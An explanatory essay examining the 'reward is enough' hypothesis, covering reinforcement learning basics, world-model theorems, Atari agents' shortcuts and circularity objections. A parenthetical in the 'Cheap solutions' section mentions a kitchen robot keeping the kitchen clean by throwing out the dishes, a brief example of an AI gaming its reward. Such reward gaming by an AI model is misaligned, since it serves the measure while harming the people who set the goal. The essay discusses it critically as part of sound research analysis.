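# The claim that reward maximisation is enough for general intelligence

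## What does the claim say?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that perception, memory, language, planning and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve a single purpose in both animals and machines, which is to obtain reward. "Reward" here means a number that measures how well a learner is doing. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all then worked at the AI company DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in *Reward is enough*, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published online on 24 May 2021.

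The article offers an explanation of what intelligence is for and a prediction about what certain learning machines will become. These two claims are easy to confuse. Both use terms from reinforcement learning, which need to be explained first.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the problem of acting to collect as much reward as possible over time. The term also refers to methods that learn to do this by trial and error. The problem has two parts: the agent, which is only the decision-making system, and the environment, which is everything outside it, including the agent's own body. For a squirrel, the brain is the agent, and the eyes, legs and teeth are part of the environment, along with nuts, the weather and other squirrels.

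At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$ and responds with an action $A_t$. Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function $\alpha$ of everything that has happened so far:

$$A_t = \alpha(H_t), \qquad H_t = O_1, A_1, \dots, O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t$$

The environment is a second function, $\varepsilon$, which takes the history, the latest action and some random noise $\eta_t$, and returns the next observation:

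$$O_{t+1} = \varepsilon(H_t, A_t, \eta_t)$$

The loop then repeats. Because $\alpha$ takes the whole history as its input, it already includes learning. An agent with a longer or different past may act differently in what looks like the same situation.

Part of what the agent observes at each step is the reward $R_t$, a single number that comes from the environment and measures progress towards a goal. Legg and Hutter (2007) gave a simple example in *Universal Intelligence*. A player guesses whether none, one or two of two tossed coins will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best guess is always "one", which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up on average in 81 rounds out of 100 and one head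 in only 18. A player who isn't told about the bias can discover it by keeping count, and will earn far more by switching to "two".

The agent tries to maximise its total reward, which can be added up in more than one way. Legg and Hutter compared an agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 at every step with an agent that spends 80 steps exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every time. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 steps the first has 900 and the second 936. Which one did better depends on how much later reward counts. Later reward is often discounted: if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is ten steps away and about 0.004 at a hundred steps, and the quick agent does better however long the run. Silver and colleagues leave the choice open. They define a problem as an environment with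 a reward signal plus a cumulative objective, which may be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum or an average per step.

An agent learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has experienced. It also learns a value function, which is a prediction of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Sutton used chess to explain the value function in a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Every reward in a chess game is zero until the game ends, but throughout the game a player has a sense of doing better or worse, and that sense is the value function. Sutton gave good news about a research grant as a similar example, because the news brings no immediate reward but raises the amount a person expects later.

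Silver and colleagues define the problem broadly. The environment may be real or simulated, may change over time and may contain other agents, including people. People may even be the source of the reward, by pressing a thumbs-up button or filling in a questionnaire. The agent has limited memory or a limited number of neurons, and events continue while it computes. For example, a lion keeps attacking while an animal works out whether to run.

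### An explanation and a prediction

The explanatory claim, called the "Reward-is-Enough" hypothesis, is that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", which means they are useful as a means to it. On this view, a squirrel remembers where it buried its nuts because remembering gets it fed. This explanation applies whether the memory came from evolution, from learning or, in a robot, from an engineer. "Reward is Enough" describes the hypothesis as "agnostic to the nature of the agent".

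"Reward is Enough" claims that the abilities associated with intelligence would arise as by-products of maximising an ordinary reward, such as one for food or a clean kitchen, without anyone rewarding each ability separately. It also claims that many different rewards would produce them. This is "much stronger" than the claim that a reward maximiser can learn almost any behaviour if it is rewarded for that behaviour. For example, an agent that is good at collecting reward will name objects if it is rewarded each time it names one correctly.

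"Reward is enough" later makes a practical claim that it does not name, which this report calls "the learning conjecture". The conjecture is that powerful agents that learn from their own experience how to get more reward, when placed in complex environments, "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence". Elsewhere the article refers to a rich environment, meaning one so varied that an agent needs many different abilities to earn high reward. According to the article, the conjecture, if right, offers a complete route to artificial general intelligence, a machine with the flexible ability humans have to achieve many kinds of goal in many contexts.

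"Reward is enough" states its claim with varying confidence. The abstract says that reward-maximising agents "could constitute a solution" to artificial general intelligence. The body says they "will in practice" give rise to intelligence, and the conclusion returns to "could". The firmest wording is the one worth testing, but it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast with a deadline, since the paper gives no date.

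"Reward is enough" links its hypothesis and its conjecture by arguing that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward, then any ability its environment repeatedly demands must eventually appear in its behaviour. The argument depends mostly on the condition that the agent can keep improving in this way. The hypothesis concerns what high reward requires, and the conjecture adds that real learning algorithms, running on real machines for a feasible length of time, can meet that condition.

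Either claim could therefore be true while the other is false. If every ability a squirrel has serves its food supply, but a machine starting from nothing would need longer than the age of the universe to find those abilities by trial and error, then the explanation is correct but the prediction is wrong. The reverse would be true if engineers built a reinforcement learning agent that became generally intelligent, but some human abilities (perhaps musical ones) turned out to serve no reward, because the explanation is supposed to cover all intelligence.

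*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and Sutton, two of the 2021 article's authors, brings the hypothesis considerably closer to the conjecture. A footnote restates the hypothesis, saying that intelligence "can emerge naturally from the maximisation of reward". "Emerge" describes what happens, whereas the earlier phrase "understood as subserving" concerned how to explain it. The footnote also makes explicit that the environment may contain human interaction and that the reward may rest on human feedback, which the 2021 article had already allowed.

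### The reward hypothesis

An older idea, the reward hypothesis, has a confusingly similar name. Sutton proposed it in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received from the world. Silver and colleagues warn readers in a footnote not to confuse it with their own hypothesis.

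The reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as a reward, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is that pursuing a reward requires intelligence. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards*, from McGill University, quote the two under separate headings and formalise only the reward hypothesis.

An objection to the reward hypothesis may not refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis. If a single number could not capture some goal, the reward hypothesis would be false as a claim about all goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) worked out which conditions a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold. The reward-is-enough hypothesis could still hold, at least in part, because it needs only that some rewards, such as hunger, are demanding enough to require the whole range of abilities. The objection would still count against it if the goal were one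 that humans actually have and that some human ability exists to serve.

### One objective for each ability

Silver and colleagues contrast their view with the practice of dividing intelligence into separate abilities and giving each its own objective. Vision researchers, for example, have trained systems to make as few errors as possible on pictures that people have labelled. Language researchers have used objectives such as parsing sentences, tagging parts of speech and detecting sentiment. Researchers studying social intelligence have usually used game theory to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Researchers have often treated imitation as reproducing a teacher's recorded actions.

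*Reward is Enough* objects to giving each ability its own objective for two reasons. First, a separate objective describes what an ability does but doesn't explain why anything should have it. One can build a system that is good at telling crocodiles from logs, but an animal needs to tell them apart because crocodiles eat animals. Second, abilities developed separately are hard to combine. Work on the board game Go long had this trouble, with different mathematics for openings, tactics and endgames, until DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play from wins and losses alone. Another set of McGill slides, also titled *Reward is Enough*, grants that separate objectives brought great progress in specialised directions, but also finds the results hard to combine. The slides present the article as a "thought experiment" and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.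 That title has some merit, since it drops "reward", the word that causes the most argument, and keeps the two things the authors care about.

Silver and colleagues criticise the habit of studying each ability as a separate problem, but by 2021 language research was already abandoning it for a reason unconnected with reward. They note that systems trained on the single objective of predicting text in a very large collection had made progress on many of the old subproblems at once. Prediction was therefore already a rival to reward as a single objective that yields many abilities. They reply that prediction gives no principle for choosing actions. A system may predict perfectly what would follow from each of two moves and still have no basis for preferring one. This is a fair point about prediction alone, but it is less clear how far it applies when the text being predicted is full of people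 choosing what to do.

### Where the idea comes from

Both the emphasis on goals and the use of reward predate the article. It takes its working definition from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. But when asked in the same piece whether there was a solid definition that didn't refer to human intelligence, McCarthy answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He also complained that chess programs substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding. He cared how a system reached its goal, which Silver and colleagues deliberately leave out of their hypothesis.

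Legg and Hutter turned a similar definition into a formula. They wrote that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then had to find a way for an agent to know what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one. Explaining it in words would demand language, which even a dog mostly lacks. So they used a reward signal, much as an animal trainer uses treats. Their score for an agent $\pi$ is

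$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$ (capped at 1), and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. In plain words, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) glosses it, the score adds up how well the agent does everywhere, with simpler environments counting for more. That weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Nor can anyone compute the score exactly, since no general procedure finds the shortest program.

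The 2021 article keeps Legg and Hutter's use of reward but gives a different source for generality. Legg and Hutter based generality on the number of environments. They observed that Garry Kasparov could still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless without human help. Silver and colleagues claim that generality can come from one reward in one environment, if that environment is rich enough that the agent keeps meeting new problems.

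Hanson thought the claim resembled behaviourism, an older school of psychology that explained behaviour through stimulus, response and reinforcement. Sutton accepted part of the comparison. He traced his interest in reinforcement learning to research on how animals learn, but said that behaviourists had barred talk of what goes on inside the mind, while AI research is all about the inside. The article makes a similar distinction, since a reinforcement learning agent may build and use an internal state.

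### Enough for the problem

Hanson's main complaint to Sutton was that the article said very little about internal models, the representations an agent uses to work out what its actions will lead to. Sutton replied that they could not be in it because the article was about the problem, not methods of solving it. "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution", he said. An agent does need a model to get reward, but his point was that the reward specifies the problem fully enough to drive the creation of the model, so nobody has to add "build a model" as a further objective.

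Sutton tied this to the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three levels of explaining a computing system: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithms it uses, and what physical system it runs on. Sutton places reinforcement learning at the first level, whereas the choice between neural networks and symbolic rules belongs to the second.

This makes the title a good deal less provocative, and as a gloss on the explanatory claim it works well. It does not cover everything in the article. The learning conjecture is about solutions, if only in outline, since it names learning by trial and error as the way to get a reward-maximising agent. And in the same conversation Hanson offered Sutton a much bolder summary, that an agent attempting to maximise reward in some general context will become generally intelligent. "It's not unfair", Sutton answered. (He also remarked that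 anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", which raises a difficulty of its own.)

"Reward is Enough" explicitly offers no design for an agent. It leaves other researchers to decide whether to improve the policy directly or through subgoals such as predicting value, learning a model and planning, and it acknowledges that a good agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet. It also gives no theoretical guarantee about sample efficiency (how much experience an agent needs before it performs well). How fast and how far abilities develop will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into the learner, and the paper concedes that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails altogether. This is a large concession for the learning conjecture, because an agent that needed a billion years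 of experience to become intelligent would be useless to anyone who wants to build one, but it does not weaken the explanatory claim.

"Reward is Enough" allows an agent to start with some knowledge already built in, because some environments demand it. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. The agent may also learn from much more than the reward number. It can predict its own observations, build a model from them or watch what other agents do, as long as this helps it to collect more reward later, which is its only objective.

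## Why would maximising one reward require many abilities?

The case for the reward-is-enough hypothesis is an argument about environments. Silver and colleagues reason that the natural world is too complex for an animal to succeed in it without sophisticated abilities, so any behaviour that maximises reward there "must necessarily exhibit those abilities". For a single ability X, such as memory, the argument runs:

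- Demand: no agent can get high reward in this environment without X.
- Performance: this agent gets high reward in this environment.
- Conclusion: this agent has X.

The inference is valid. If nobody can open a safe without the combination, and Maria has opened the safe, then she had the combination. Rejecting the conclusion requires denying a premise, for instance by showing that she drilled the safe open.

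Silver and colleagues assume Performance in the hypothesis. They ask what an agent that is good at collecting reward would be like. Whether any real learning algorithm can produce such an agent is a question for the learning conjecture. The truth of the hypothesis therefore depends on Demand, and it needs a separate Demand premise for every ability it claims to explain.

The strength of Demand depends on how much reward counts as high. Write $V^*$ for the most reward that any agent could get in the environment, and $V_{-X}$ for the most that an agent without X could get. An agent that gets more than $V_{-X}$ must have X. If X helps even slightly, $V^*$ is greater than $V_{-X}$, so a perfect maximiser must have X. But real animals aren't perfect maximisers, and one that gets $V_{-X}$ or less might lack X. The paper is mostly about maximising reward, which makes Demand easy to satisfy but Performance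 very hard for any real creature to satisfy. The hypothesis can explain the abilities of real animals only if each ability makes a large difference to reward.

### The squirrel and the seven abilities

The paper's main illustration is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, know something about nuts, gather them, plan where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff about them so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. Collecting even one nut takes skill, because nuts vary in size and shape and lie on branches, leaves or soil, and the squirrel may be old or injured and has to work in wind, rain or snow. The reward depends only on hunger, but the squirrel needs many abilities to maximise it because conditions in the forest and in its own body vary.

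Silver and colleagues think many other rewards would produce the same abilities in the same forest, including rewards for living longer, avoiding pain or having more offspring. They make a similar claim even about a reward for collecting pebbles. They write cautiously that the squirrel's brain "must presumably have" the abilities they list, without giving a proof or measurement of Demand.

They then take seven abilities in turn and compare the usual way of defining each with what reward would add.

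"Reward is Enough" defines knowledge as information inside the agent. It argues that a successful agent has to learn what its own life requires, because the knowledge useful across all its possible lives is more than one brain can hold. An early human, for example, might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have gone on to hunt or farm, or to lose their sight or hearing.

Researchers usually define perception as labelling a set of examples with as few errors as possible. Reward also depends on the consequences of each error and the effort of perceiving, which this definition leaves out. Mistaking a crocodile for a log has different consequences for a swimmer and a walker, and turning to check for a predator takes time and energy. Maximising reward can also require an animal to act in order to perceive, as when it hits a nut with a rock to see whether the nut will break.

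The usual target for social intelligence is a Nash equilibrium. A reward maximiser treats other agents as part of its environment, so it can exploit their mistakes, whereas equilibrium play might only guard against a perfect opponent. It may also learn to bluff, or to act partly at random so that nobody can exploit it.

Language models learn to predict text. Reward adds a purpose, because a sentence changes what other people do: a salesperson chooses words that sell, and someone who says "fetch" to a dog gets the stick. People may also need language for events that no existing text covers, such as a new disease. (Critics doubt that a single number can capture everything in language and social life, but that is an objection to the reward and leaves the argument from demand alone.)

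Generalisation usually means applying a solution from one problem to another, such as from photographs to paintings. In the paper's account, it happens within one continuous life. An animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day and may have to cope with a drought or an injury, without being told where one task ends and the next begins.

In standard work on imitation, the learner copies from a record of a teacher's actions, but a baby watching its mother has no such record. It has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, and other people may show it behaviour it should avoid. For the paper, imitation even includes getting the idea of a bridge from a log that has fallen across a stream.

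Silver and colleagues discuss general intelligence last, and they consider one varied life instead of Legg and Hutter's many environments. An animal that has to forage, fight and flee to stay fed already pursues many subgoals. Silver and colleagues think a machine rewarded only for keeping its battery charged would have to do the same if its world were varied enough.

These seven discussions differ in strength. The one about learning contains an argument for Demand, based on the agent's limited capacity and the number of lives it might lead. Most of the others show only that an ability would increase reward. An agent that can anticipate others "can typically achieve" more reward, and on imitation the authors say they "speculate". A perfect maximiser must have any ability that increases its reward, but to tell whether a real squirrel must have it, we would need to know how much reward the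 ability adds, and the paper doesn't estimate that for any of the seven.

### Ten holes

A made-up example shows what determines how much ability is needed. A squirrel has buried a nut in one of ten holes. It gets a reward of 5 for finding the nut and loses 1 for each hole it opens.

Suppose the squirrel picks a hole at random each time. If it doesn't remember which one, it has to open one hole after another until it finds the nut. That takes between one and ten openings, all equally likely, so the average is $(1+2+\dots+10)/10 = 5.5$. The squirrel nets $5 - 5.5 = -0.5$ on average and would do better not to search. A squirrel that remembers the hole opens only that one and nets 4.

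If the nut is instead always in the first hole, a squirrel that always opens that hole also nets 4 and gains nothing from memory. The reward is still 5 for a nut and −1 for opening a hole. Only the environment has changed, so the need for memory comes from the environment.

There are cases in between. Let $p$ be the chance that the nut is in the first hole, and let the other nine holes be equally likely otherwise. A squirrel that starts with the first hole and works along the row opens $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 6 = 6 - 5p$ holes on average, and nets $5p - 1$. Compared with that habit, memory is worth

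$$4 - (5p - 1) = 5(1 - p)$$

per nut. At $p = 0.9$ this is only 0.5. If remembering had its own cost, say 1 per nut, then the squirrel with the higher total reward would be the forgetful one, even though the nut turns up somewhere else one time in ten. An environment can vary and still not vary enough to make an ability worth having.

The example also assumes that memory is the only way to locate the nut. A squirrel that could smell the nut through the soil would net 4 wherever the nut was. With changing holes, a squirrel would then need either memory or a good sense of smell, and nobody could tell which it had from the fact that it was well fed.

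AlphaZero learns only from wins and losses, so its reward is the same in different environments, such as Go and chess. Silver and colleagues report that it learned to balance influence against territory in Go, while the same algorithm learned about piece mobility and king safety in chess. Since the reward and the learning method were the same, the difference came from the rules of the games.

### Must a capable agent know how its world works?

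Nobody has proved a Demand premise for the natural world, but there are proofs for simplified worlds. The closest proof is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which shows that any agent good enough at a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a world model, meaning knowledge of what each action is likely to lead to.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the odds that an action leads from one state to another never change. The agent takes a goal as an instruction. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, and a goal may also offer alternatives ("repair the machine or find an engineer"). A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.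 The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best chance any agent could have.

From such an agent's policy alone, an observer can work out the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate $\hat{P}$ is off by at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

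For an outcome with even odds, an agent that always matches the best one reveals the outcome's probability to within 0.1 on goals of depth 51, and to within 0.01 on goals of depth 5,001. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one still reveals the probability to within 0.1 if it can manage goals of depth 101. Carrying out long plans, even unreliably, therefore takes accurate knowledge.

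In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. For example, suppose a lever drops a nut on 30% of pulls. The observer tells the agent to pull it 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, getting at most $r$ nuts or getting more than $r$. Each goal requires a different first move, so that move reveals the agent's choice. A competent agent chooses "more than 10" when $r$ is 10 and "at most 60" when $r$ is 60. As the observer raises $r$, the agent switches goals at about 30, which tells the observer the lever's odds without touching it. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

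Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

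Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal concerns only the next step, an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which lever is more likely to drop a nut, not how likely. Also, even when a world model can be recovered from the policy, the agent may not use that model for planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they can see only in part. The extended result requires competence at fewer goals, but still at a great many.

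The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at many goals, whereas Silver and colleagues claim that one reward is enough. A squirrel that only wants food never has to bet on getting at most 30 nuts. A defender can answer that maximising one reward in a rich environment requires achieving many subgoals, so a well-fed squirrel will be good at reaching many different places and outcomes, and something like the theorem will apply to it. But this answer assumes the Demand premise, which the theorem does not support.

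For an agent with one reward, the known result is much weaker. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. A simple policy picks one action for each state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. If an observer initially knows nothing about the environment's transition probabilities, each policy is equally likely to be the best one. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction $1/m^n$ of the original set, which is $n \log_2 m$ bits of information. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full world model of the same environment consists of 1,900 separate probabilities. The number of bits is the same for any reward that isn't equal in all states.

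The 46 bits are only what it takes to write down the policy, and a fixed habit takes as many bits as a clever plan. The result is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the paper's view that the choice of reward matters little. Richens and colleagues make a similar complaint about the good regulator theorem of 1970, under which an agent would count as having a model of its world even if it did the same thing in every state. Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about what form a world model takes, and their proof covers only optimal agents that have no memory and see the whole state.

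Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem that is closer to the paper's picture. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they hold the objective fixed and let the environment change in many ways, for instance by shifting a variable or setting it to a new value. They show that if an agent keeps doing well through a large enough set of these changes, an observer can use its behaviour to recover an approximate causal model, a map of what influences what, for everything that affects the objective. As with the ten holes, the agent needs this knowledge because the environment varies, while the reward stays the same. The comparison is limited because the proof excludes tasks, such as burying nuts, in which the agent's actions change the environment on the way to the objective. It does cover tasks such as labelling pictures, where the label doesn't alter the picture.

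### Cheap solutions

Someone with a drill can open the safe without the combination. Demand fails in the same way whenever an agent has a cheaper route to high reward than the ability that people expected it to need. (Some cheap routes do damage, as when a kitchen robot keeps the kitchen clean by throwing out the dishes, but an agent can also take one while doing exactly what its designer wanted.)

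Silver and colleagues cite agents trained on old Atari video games as practical evidence. They write that agents trained to maximise the score learned the aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control that each game demanded. In *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game, an agent can estimate the ball's height without following the ball, because the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that had learned to watch the opponent's paddle. Their play got worse when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced an agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have concluded that it was playing the way a person does.

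To find out how common this is, Blüml and colleagues altered the games in ways that should not make them harder. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They tested agents trained with several learning methods on 17 games with up to four variations each, without retraining the agents. Every kind of agent lost a significant part of its score across the whole set. They also had 128 people play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes before trying its variation, and people adapted far better than the agents.

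That study's title overstates its results. One type of agent, IMPALA, kept an average score above the human expert level even on the altered games. Another, SCoBots, which receives the scene as a set of objects, lost only about 20%, the smallest drop of any type tested. The human players also had a lifetime of experience in a richer environment than Atari, so a supporter of the hypothesis would expect them to cope with parked cars better than an agent trained only on *Freeway*.

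An even simpler solution needs no perception. The original Atari games always respond in the same way to the same inputs, so a player can succeed by memorising a winning sequence of moves, like the squirrel whose nut is always in the first hole. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses a program called the Brute that exploits this, and proposes sticky actions as a remedy. As *Dopamine* (2018) explains, the game then sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen. A memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game, so high scores require an agent that reacts to what it sees. Many learned policies still score well under these conditions. For example, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the human baseline with sticky actions.

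Sticky actions make only one ability necessary. Blüml and colleagues trained their agents with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step, and the agents still relied on shortcuts. Randomly delaying the player's own paddle does not change the relationship between the opponent's paddle and the ball. To make ball-tracking necessary, a designer has to notice that relationship and vary it.

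These cases don't refute the hypothesis, because Silver and colleagues claim only that agents will have the abilities their environments require, and in each case the environment turned out not to require the ability. They can also reasonably say that the natural world varies in so many ways at once that few shortcuts keep working for long. This is plausible for the squirrel, though nobody has measured it. The cases are a bigger problem for the learning conjecture, because anyone who wants to build an intelligent agent this way needs an environment that requires the right abilities, and the *Pong* agents show that people can misjudge what a simple game requires, even after watching an agent play it well.

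## Is the claim circular or impossible to test?

In July 2021, two months after *Reward is enough* appeared, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), accused its authors of arguing in a circle. He reduced their explanatory claim to three propositions:

- Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
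- Success is measured by maximising reward.

Together, the last two make intelligence the ability to maximise reward. The claim then becomes that maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward. Roitblat compared it to a joke in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, where a student doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, an answer that only renames what needed explaining.

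In a conversation with Hanson for AIhub, Sutton said that a general reward maximiser is intelligent "almost by definition", which comes close to conceding that the claim is circular. If that is the whole claim, it is true by definition and needs no experiment to confirm it.

However, Roitblat's third proposition relies on an incomplete quotation. He quotes "Thus, success, as measured by maximising reward", but the sentence in the article by Silver and colleagues continues "demands a variety of abilities associated with intelligence". That is the Demand premise, and no definition makes it true. Defining intelligence as achieving goals doesn't settle whether a squirrel needs a memory to stay fed, because a squirrel that always finds its nut in the first hole it checks doesn't need one.

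Roitblat's charge of circularity applies to the word "intelligence" but not to memory, perception or language. It is most damaging for general intelligence, which is itself an ability to achieve goals. Explaining that ability by success at achieving goals is fairly close to explaining sleep by a sleep-inducing power. But even this explanation is not completely circular, because "Reward is Enough" claims that pursuing one goal in a varied world requires the ability to achieve many goals, and that could be false.

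### Every behaviour maximises some reward

A more serious problem has a short proof. Take any policy $\pi$ at all, and define a reward that depends on the history $h$ and the action $a$:

$$r(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The article's own formalism allows such a reward. An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 1 at every step, which adds up to $T$ after $T$ steps. No agent can get more than 1 at any step, so no agent can beat $\pi$. An agent that departs from $\pi$ even once ends with at most $T-1$. Therefore $\pi$ is optimal, and nothing that behaves differently is. Discounting later rewards changes the totals but not the result. (If $\pi$ sometimes acts at random, the reward can pay 1 for any action that $\pi$ might take. Then $\pi$ is still optimal, though other policies may tie with it.)

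The proof does not require $\pi$ to be intelligent. A squirrel that buries its nuts and starves beside them is maximising some reward, and so is a squirrel that runs in circles. Even a stone is, if we count it as an agent whose only action is to do nothing. If "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" means only that some reward exists which the behaviour maximises, then the hypothesis is true of everything and has nothing in particular to do with intelligence.

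There is a converse. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from behaviour they assumed to be optimal and asked which rewards it could be maximising. They worked out the complete set for environments with finitely many states. Label the actions so that the policy takes action $a_1$ in every state. The condition, as Fischer (2012) sets it out in a summary of their result, is

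$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_a$ lists the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. The expression $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the policy's value function. The inequality therefore requires $a_1$ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

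If the reward is the same number $c$ in every state, then every state is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$. All actions therefore lead to equally valuable states, and the left-hand side is zero. The condition then holds for any policy, and a squirrel would maximise reward whatever it did.

Every behaviour is consistent with maximising certain rewards, including some that fit any behaviour at all. Watching an animal is therefore not enough to tell what it is maximising, or whether it is maximising anything.

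### Why the reward has to come first

Silver and colleagues concede the first of these results, citing the economist Gérard Debreu's 1954 work on representing preferences with numbers. They answer with the "much stronger" claim that abilities arise from rewards that nobody designed to produce them.

This answer is logically sound. It is a theorem that for every behaviour there is a reward that it maximises. It is a different claim that there are simple rewards, which one can name without looking at the behaviour, that an agent can get a lot of in this forest only if it has a memory. This second claim is about forests, and it might be false.

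The two kinds of reward differ in how much detail they require. Writing out the made-to-measure reward $r(h,a)$ requires writing out $\pi$ first. If $\pi$ includes skill at hiding nuts, so does the reward, and the explanation is as long as the behaviour it explains. A reward for low hunger takes one line and doesn't mention nuts, hiding places or memory. If an agent that maximises it still remembers hiding places, the need for memory came from the forest rather than from the reward.

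The two rewards also differ in new situations. An observer who fits $r(h,a)$ to a squirrel's recorded behaviour doesn't know what reward it gives after an unrecorded history, because $\pi(h)$ is unknown there, whereas the hunger reward still applies in forests the squirrel has never visited.

The answer works only if the reward is named before anyone looks at the behaviour. This is easy for a machine like AlphaZero, whose programmers fixed its reward before it had played a game, but harder for animals. Silver and colleagues suggest several rewards for the squirrel besides satiation, and note that the reward an agent learns from may differ from the goal it is there to serve. Each of these is reasonable, but an author who can switch between them has many ways to fit the reward to whatever the animal does.

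Hanson put an awkward case to Sutton that shows how this can happen. In the 1970s, he said, researchers trained animals to press a lever several times for each bit of food, then put a bowl of free food at the back of the cage. The animals mostly ignored the bowl and kept pressing. When the researchers locked the lever, the animals ate some of the free food, then went straight back to check whether the lever worked again. If food is the reward and work is a penalty, this behaviour does not maximise reward. Sutton replied that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include intrinsic motivation, such as valuing an understanding of the world for its own sake.

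He may well be right. But an observer who had expected the animals to go to the bowl would have been wrong, and the response was to propose a different reward and keep the claim that there is one. Sutton calls the idea of a single number his "null hypothesis" and means to hold on to it for as long as he can.

In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, argued that people don't maximise a single reward, because a typical criminal has a poor lifetime income even though better-paid alternatives exist. This refutes only the claim that criminals maximise lifetime income, which Silver and colleagues never made. He is more convincing on entrepreneurs, whose expected earnings from innovation he thinks are negligible or slightly negative. One can explain their choice by adding a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to the reward, but he argues that if one keeps adding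 things until the sum comes out right, nobody can identify what the entrepreneur is maximising.

### The Martian and the sunflower seeds

Psychologists argued about this kind of circularity long before reinforcement learning agents existed. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds, roughly, that animals come to repeat whatever leads to a satisfying result. He defined a satisfying state as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to reach. In a 1947 review of the law, Leo Postman pointed out that an unkind critic could reword it as "The animal does what it does because it does it".

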